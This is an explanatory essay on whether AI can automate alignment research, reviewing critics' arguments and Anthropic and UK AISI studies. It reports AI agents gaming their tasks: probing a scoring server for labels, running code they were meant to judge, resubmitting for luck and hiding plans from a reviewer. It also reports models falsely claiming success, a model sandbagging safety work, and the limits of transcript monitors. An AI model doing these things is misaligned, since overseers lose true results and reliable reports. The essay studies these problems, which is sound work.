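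Without an agreement like that, a lab might have to stop on its own at the last minute and solve alignment in whatever time its lead allowed. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* has a good ending roughly like this. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, warned in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that this was a "terrifying path" and that nobody should aim for it.

### How far the critics disagree

Many people who take these objections seriously still want labs to automate alignment research. Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot" at doing it safely if labs find adequate ways to evaluate the research, prevent AI from scheming against them (or get good research out of it anyway), and commit enough time, computing power and staff. Carlsmith has no clever solution to the last condition and thinks it is quite possible that labs will fail at any of the three.

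Carlsmith would start with the alignment research that is easiest to test by experiment, then use the results to automate the rest more safely. People could supervise throughout, so his version doesn't require handover. He also wants capabilities research to slow down, but he doubts the world will manage a pause long enough for humans to do all the work themselves.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, is much less hopeful, but for a different reason from Yudkowsky. He expects early automated researchers to fail mainly by producing work that looks good but isn't, without intending to deceive anyone. People who don't understand the problem well enough to solve it would accept the work and build on it. If he is right, catching scheming AIs would not solve the larger problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* similarly concludes that research agents could produce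 convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments even if they weren't scheming.

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center. He led alignment at OpenAI, where he helped invent RLHF, and recently joined its board. In November 2026 he spoke as a private citizen to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture) and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI will find the solution while it is rapidly improving itself.

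That is recognisably the labs' plan, although Christiano's estimate of the danger is closer to what MIRI might say. He told Patel he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down, and something like a 10% risk of AI taking over in that time. He wants labs to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If China could steal a superintelligence halfway through its development, the lab that built it could no longer risk stopping when something went wrong.

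### What MIRI wants instead

MIRI has no better technical plan. When someone asked about its own plan under the December 2022 post, a staff member replied that MIRI had no plan for solving alignment and knew of no research direction that offered significant hope. At the time, the staff member suggested that labs look for the least demanding task an AI could do to stop others from building dangerous AI, so that they would only have to align a system for that task.

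By 2025 MIRI was asking governments worldwide to halt progress towards superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves. Reaching that consensus could take several generations of researchers. MIRI's most urgent request is for an "off switch", meaning the ability to shut down or ban frontier projects. Governments would have to identify the developers, track the relevant hardware, restrict advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance on how to carry out a shutdown. This goes well beyond *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories asked for the means to slow down but didn't say when anyone should use them.

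MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively soon. That estimate depends on AI going well past human level, pursuing goals persistently, and ending up with goals its developers didn't intend. It also depends on a superintelligence with the wrong goals being able to defeat humanity, and on developers having no chance to learn from a failed attempt. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book concluded that they had left three questions open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

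Automated alignment research bears on the last question. Someone could accept everything MIRI believes about superintelligence and still think that weaker AI will help solve alignment first. To rule that out, MIRI also has to be right that no AI people can safely use will do enough good research in the time available.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* says the arguments are compatible with any probability of AI takeover between 10% and 90%. One commenter responded by comparing the question to finding the last digit of 139!, the product of every whole number from 1 to 139. The digit must be zero because one of the numbers is 10, but someone who hasn't noticed this might think any digit is possible. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had found reasoning about AI that is almost as hard to ignore once you see it. The author replied that the questions about AI were much messier.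 That seems right about whether weaker AI can do the research in time, which depends on how quickly particular abilities develop and what labs do with them. An argument as short as the one about 139! can't settle either.

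## Can people check alignment research done by AI?

If AI does most of the alignment research, people still have to tell which results are right. Leike expects checking results to take much less work than producing them. Yudkowsky disagrees, because in alignment a wrong answer can look right until someone builds a dangerous system that relies on it.

In many of Leike's examples, something other than a reviewer's opinion eventually shows whether the work is good, such as a program crashing or a phone's battery running out by lunchtime. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that reality doesn't "hit back" like this when an AI has the wrong goals. Training corrects a model's false beliefs because they lead to bad predictions, but a model with the wrong goals can pass every test its developers think of. Human raters also make systematic errors, and a model trained on their ratings learns those errors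 too. People also can't trace all the consequences of a plan that depends on things they don't know. Yudkowsky compares this to showing someone from the thirteenth century a correct design for an air conditioner, which still wouldn't help them understand why the air comes out cold.

Scientists in other fields make mistakes like this and recover. Yudkowsky thinks researchers could solve alignment too if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects the first serious failure with a sufficiently capable system to kill everyone.

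Leike argues that human researchers would otherwise be stuck too, and Yudkowsky more or less agrees that they are. He wrote that the field "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress", and that a billion dollars would mostly buy noise.

Leike listed some exceptions himself in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Shoppers can't test nutritional supplements without laboratory equipment, and poor supplements often flood the market. If reviewers can't safely run a piece of code, rewriting it might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the randomness in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. Leike would discard anything people can't rigorously evaluate. This is sensible, but it only helps if what remains is enough to align the next system.

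### A problem with an answer key

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open alignment problem called weak-to-strong supervision. A small model labelled which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and it was often wrong. A model about eight times its size then had to learn from those labels. The Claude copies looked for training methods that would bring the larger model close to the score it could reach with correct labels.

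They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

performance gap recovered = (trained strong model − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model's ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, the gap is 20 points. A method that recovers 97% of the gap brings the strong model to 60 + 0.97 × 20 = 79.4. One that recovers 23% brings it to only 64.6.

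The agents recovered 97% of the gap, compared with 23% for two of the co-authors, who had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents took five more days, or 800 hours of combined agent time, at a cost of about $18,000. They worked in separate sandboxes, shared findings on a forum, and sent predictions to a server that returned a score. Each agent got a vague suggestion about where to start, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions, the agents all settled on similar ideas and made less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans.

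This comparison somewhat favors the agents. The humans tuned other people's methods, while the agents could invent their own and submit as many attempts as they liked. With unlimited attempts, some methods will score well partly by luck, so their results on other kinds of data matter more. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the experiment, reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, still twice the human baseline. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

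Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect this was because they used a simple way of getting preferences out of the model, and they tested only one idea. But they found that the agents' methods tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents had worked on.

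Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to each question was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to be judging. Agents also learned correct labels by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. They did this for the five examples they were least sure about.

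None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Anthropic reported that the team had detected and disqualified the offending entries.

Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them. That supports Leike, at least for current models and this kind of problem. But the researchers could calculate the score only because they already had the correct labels. People supervising a superhuman system wouldn't have those labels, which is why they would need weak-to-strong supervision.

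Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could help train agents to judge less clear-cut work, such as planning a research project. A method would have to carry over from problems with known answers to problems without them, and one of the two methods tested didn't even carry over from chat to code. Wen and colleagues also expect agents rewarded only for results to produce ideas that are harder to verify. They suggest training agents to make their work easier for people to follow.

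### Ten failures with benchmarks

Anthropic's next experiment dealt with misbehaviour itself. Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open-weight model to do better on three to five public benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the model's results on every benchmark to score above zero.

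The researchers tried hard to prevent shortcuts. Agents never saw the test questions and could not train the model to imitate a stronger one. Before each run, another copy of Claude read the code to check that it followed the rules. The researchers also threw out methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times the original size, and reduced nearly all of the failures in Petri, an auditing tool that tests a model in simulated conversations. But when agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, so much depended on people having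 picked a varied set.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero while passing the capability checks.

But the humans didn't get to see their scores and try again, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also gave some agents a human idea to start from, and those agents did no better than the ones that chose their own direction. That result is more impressive, but it only shows that agents can do without human ideas once people have decided what to measure.

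A monitor that read the agents' transcripts caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score; one called it "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In other cases, agents imitated the benchmarks in their training data or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

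The true rate could be higher because the monitor relied on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning. Pachocki has reported that such reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide at OpenAI. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating this time but warns that this may not hold for future models.

Another test more closely resembled the plan of having each model align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. That version had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Training it on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the full training used in the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, so the scores don't show that the two versions would be almost equally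 safe in use.

The study's title also changed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner first published it on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the result to "well-characterized" failures. In the blog version, fixes were judged by "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The later text refers instead to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance, though the people who specify them are also fallible.

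The evidence better supports the narrower title. If a failure is new, very rare, or appears only after days of independent work, agents may have no benchmark to improve on. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their fixes would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### When ten studies agree

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider alignment work that benchmarks can't evaluate. They imagine AI agents and people preparing a safety case for the next generation of agents, and they assume that the agents aren't deliberately sabotaging the research. If the agents and people can't find a way to align the next generation, they at least know it. Bowkis and colleagues worry instead about a safety case that is wrong but convinces everyone.

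Developers can't safely test a dangerous system by giving it a real chance to do serious harm. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much that evidence shows. People can be bad at this kind of judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. The delay did little harm in physics, but an AI developer with an equally mistaken theory might deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the error.

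Human researchers have this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI to make it worse. If developers train agents on human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice, including some they wouldn't think to look for. For instance, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would let the model recognize that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people have time to read carefully, and a way to align superintelligence might depend on arguments that people can't follow at all.

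Models already misreport their work, especially on hard tasks. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors fairly easily now, but Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to catch as agents take on work that is more difficult to verify.

People can make mistakes when they combine studies, even if each study is sound by itself. Suppose ten studies all suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.1^10, or 1 in 10 billion. But suppose there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption, one that would make them all misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is then at least 5%, which is at least 500 million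 times higher.

Checking the studies one at a time might not reveal the difference, because each could still have a 10% chance of being misleading. More studies wouldn't help if they shared the assumption. Copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions, because they have the same weights and training data. Human researchers share assumptions too, but they had somewhat different teachers.

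Scalable oversight often breaks a question into parts that people can check. Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts will still require difficult judgement. For example, someone would have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the real one. Existing methods such as debate also have no good way to combine the parts when the errors in them are correlated.

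Another option is to train agents on tasks with known answers and hope the skill carries over. An agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn to design tests with the same flaw, and people who can't judge the new tests won't notice.

Bowkis and colleagues argue from general considerations and don't measure how often reviewers miss AI's errors, so we don't yet know how much worse those errors would be. They propose ways to find out. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tried to find them with AI help. Researchers could also give non-experts questions that only experts can judge well, then see which forms of assistance bring the non-experts closer to the right answers. Researchers might reduce the problem of scale by having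 agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies for people to examine closely.

### Which research the experiments cover

The two Anthropic experiments and the AI Security Institute's argument are mostly about different kinds of work. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research, conceptual research and direct alignment work. Empirical research is designing and running experiments towards a given goal, while conceptual research is working out what the goal should be and how to measure it. Direct alignment work is engineering to make a particular system more aligned, such as checking its training data or supervising it during training.

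Both experiments mainly tested empirical research. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was also direct alignment work, though people had chosen the audit and the ten failures. Neither experiment automated the conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt counts choosing a metric as conceptual, even though researchers usually do it alongside their experiments, and notes that it is often the hardest part.

Empirical alignment research requires much the same abilities as research on making AI more capable. Cotton-Barratt therefore expects companies to automate the alignment work anyway and sees little need to hurry it along. This fits Shah's view that AI should speed up both alignment and capabilities research, but only where the alignment research is empirical. Conceptual work is harder to automate because it gives no clear signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt thinks automating it well would more or less solve alignment,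 since the same AI could then work out how to automate the rest of alignment research and how far to trust the results.

A bad metric could even make automation harmful. Developers might know how to train a fairly aligned system before they know how to measure its alignment accurately. If they let agents optimise the best available measure, they could get a worse system than if they had followed their own judgement.

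A more hopeful view is that automating the measurable work would give people more time for the rest. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) proposes a large benchmark of safety research tasks with numerical scores. People would still choose the metrics and interpret surprising results. The benchmark would show which tasks people can delegate to which models. It might also help expose a model that underperforms on purpose, as OpenAI caught GPT-6 Astra doing on safety research tasks.

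People need to know which tasks to delegate to agents because agents' success rates vary widely by task. OpenAI reported an overall success rate of 46% in November, but Udinmwen found that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. OpenAI can calculate these rates because it has some way of telling whether an agent succeeded. Calculating a similar rate for conceptual alignment research would require knowing which answers were right.
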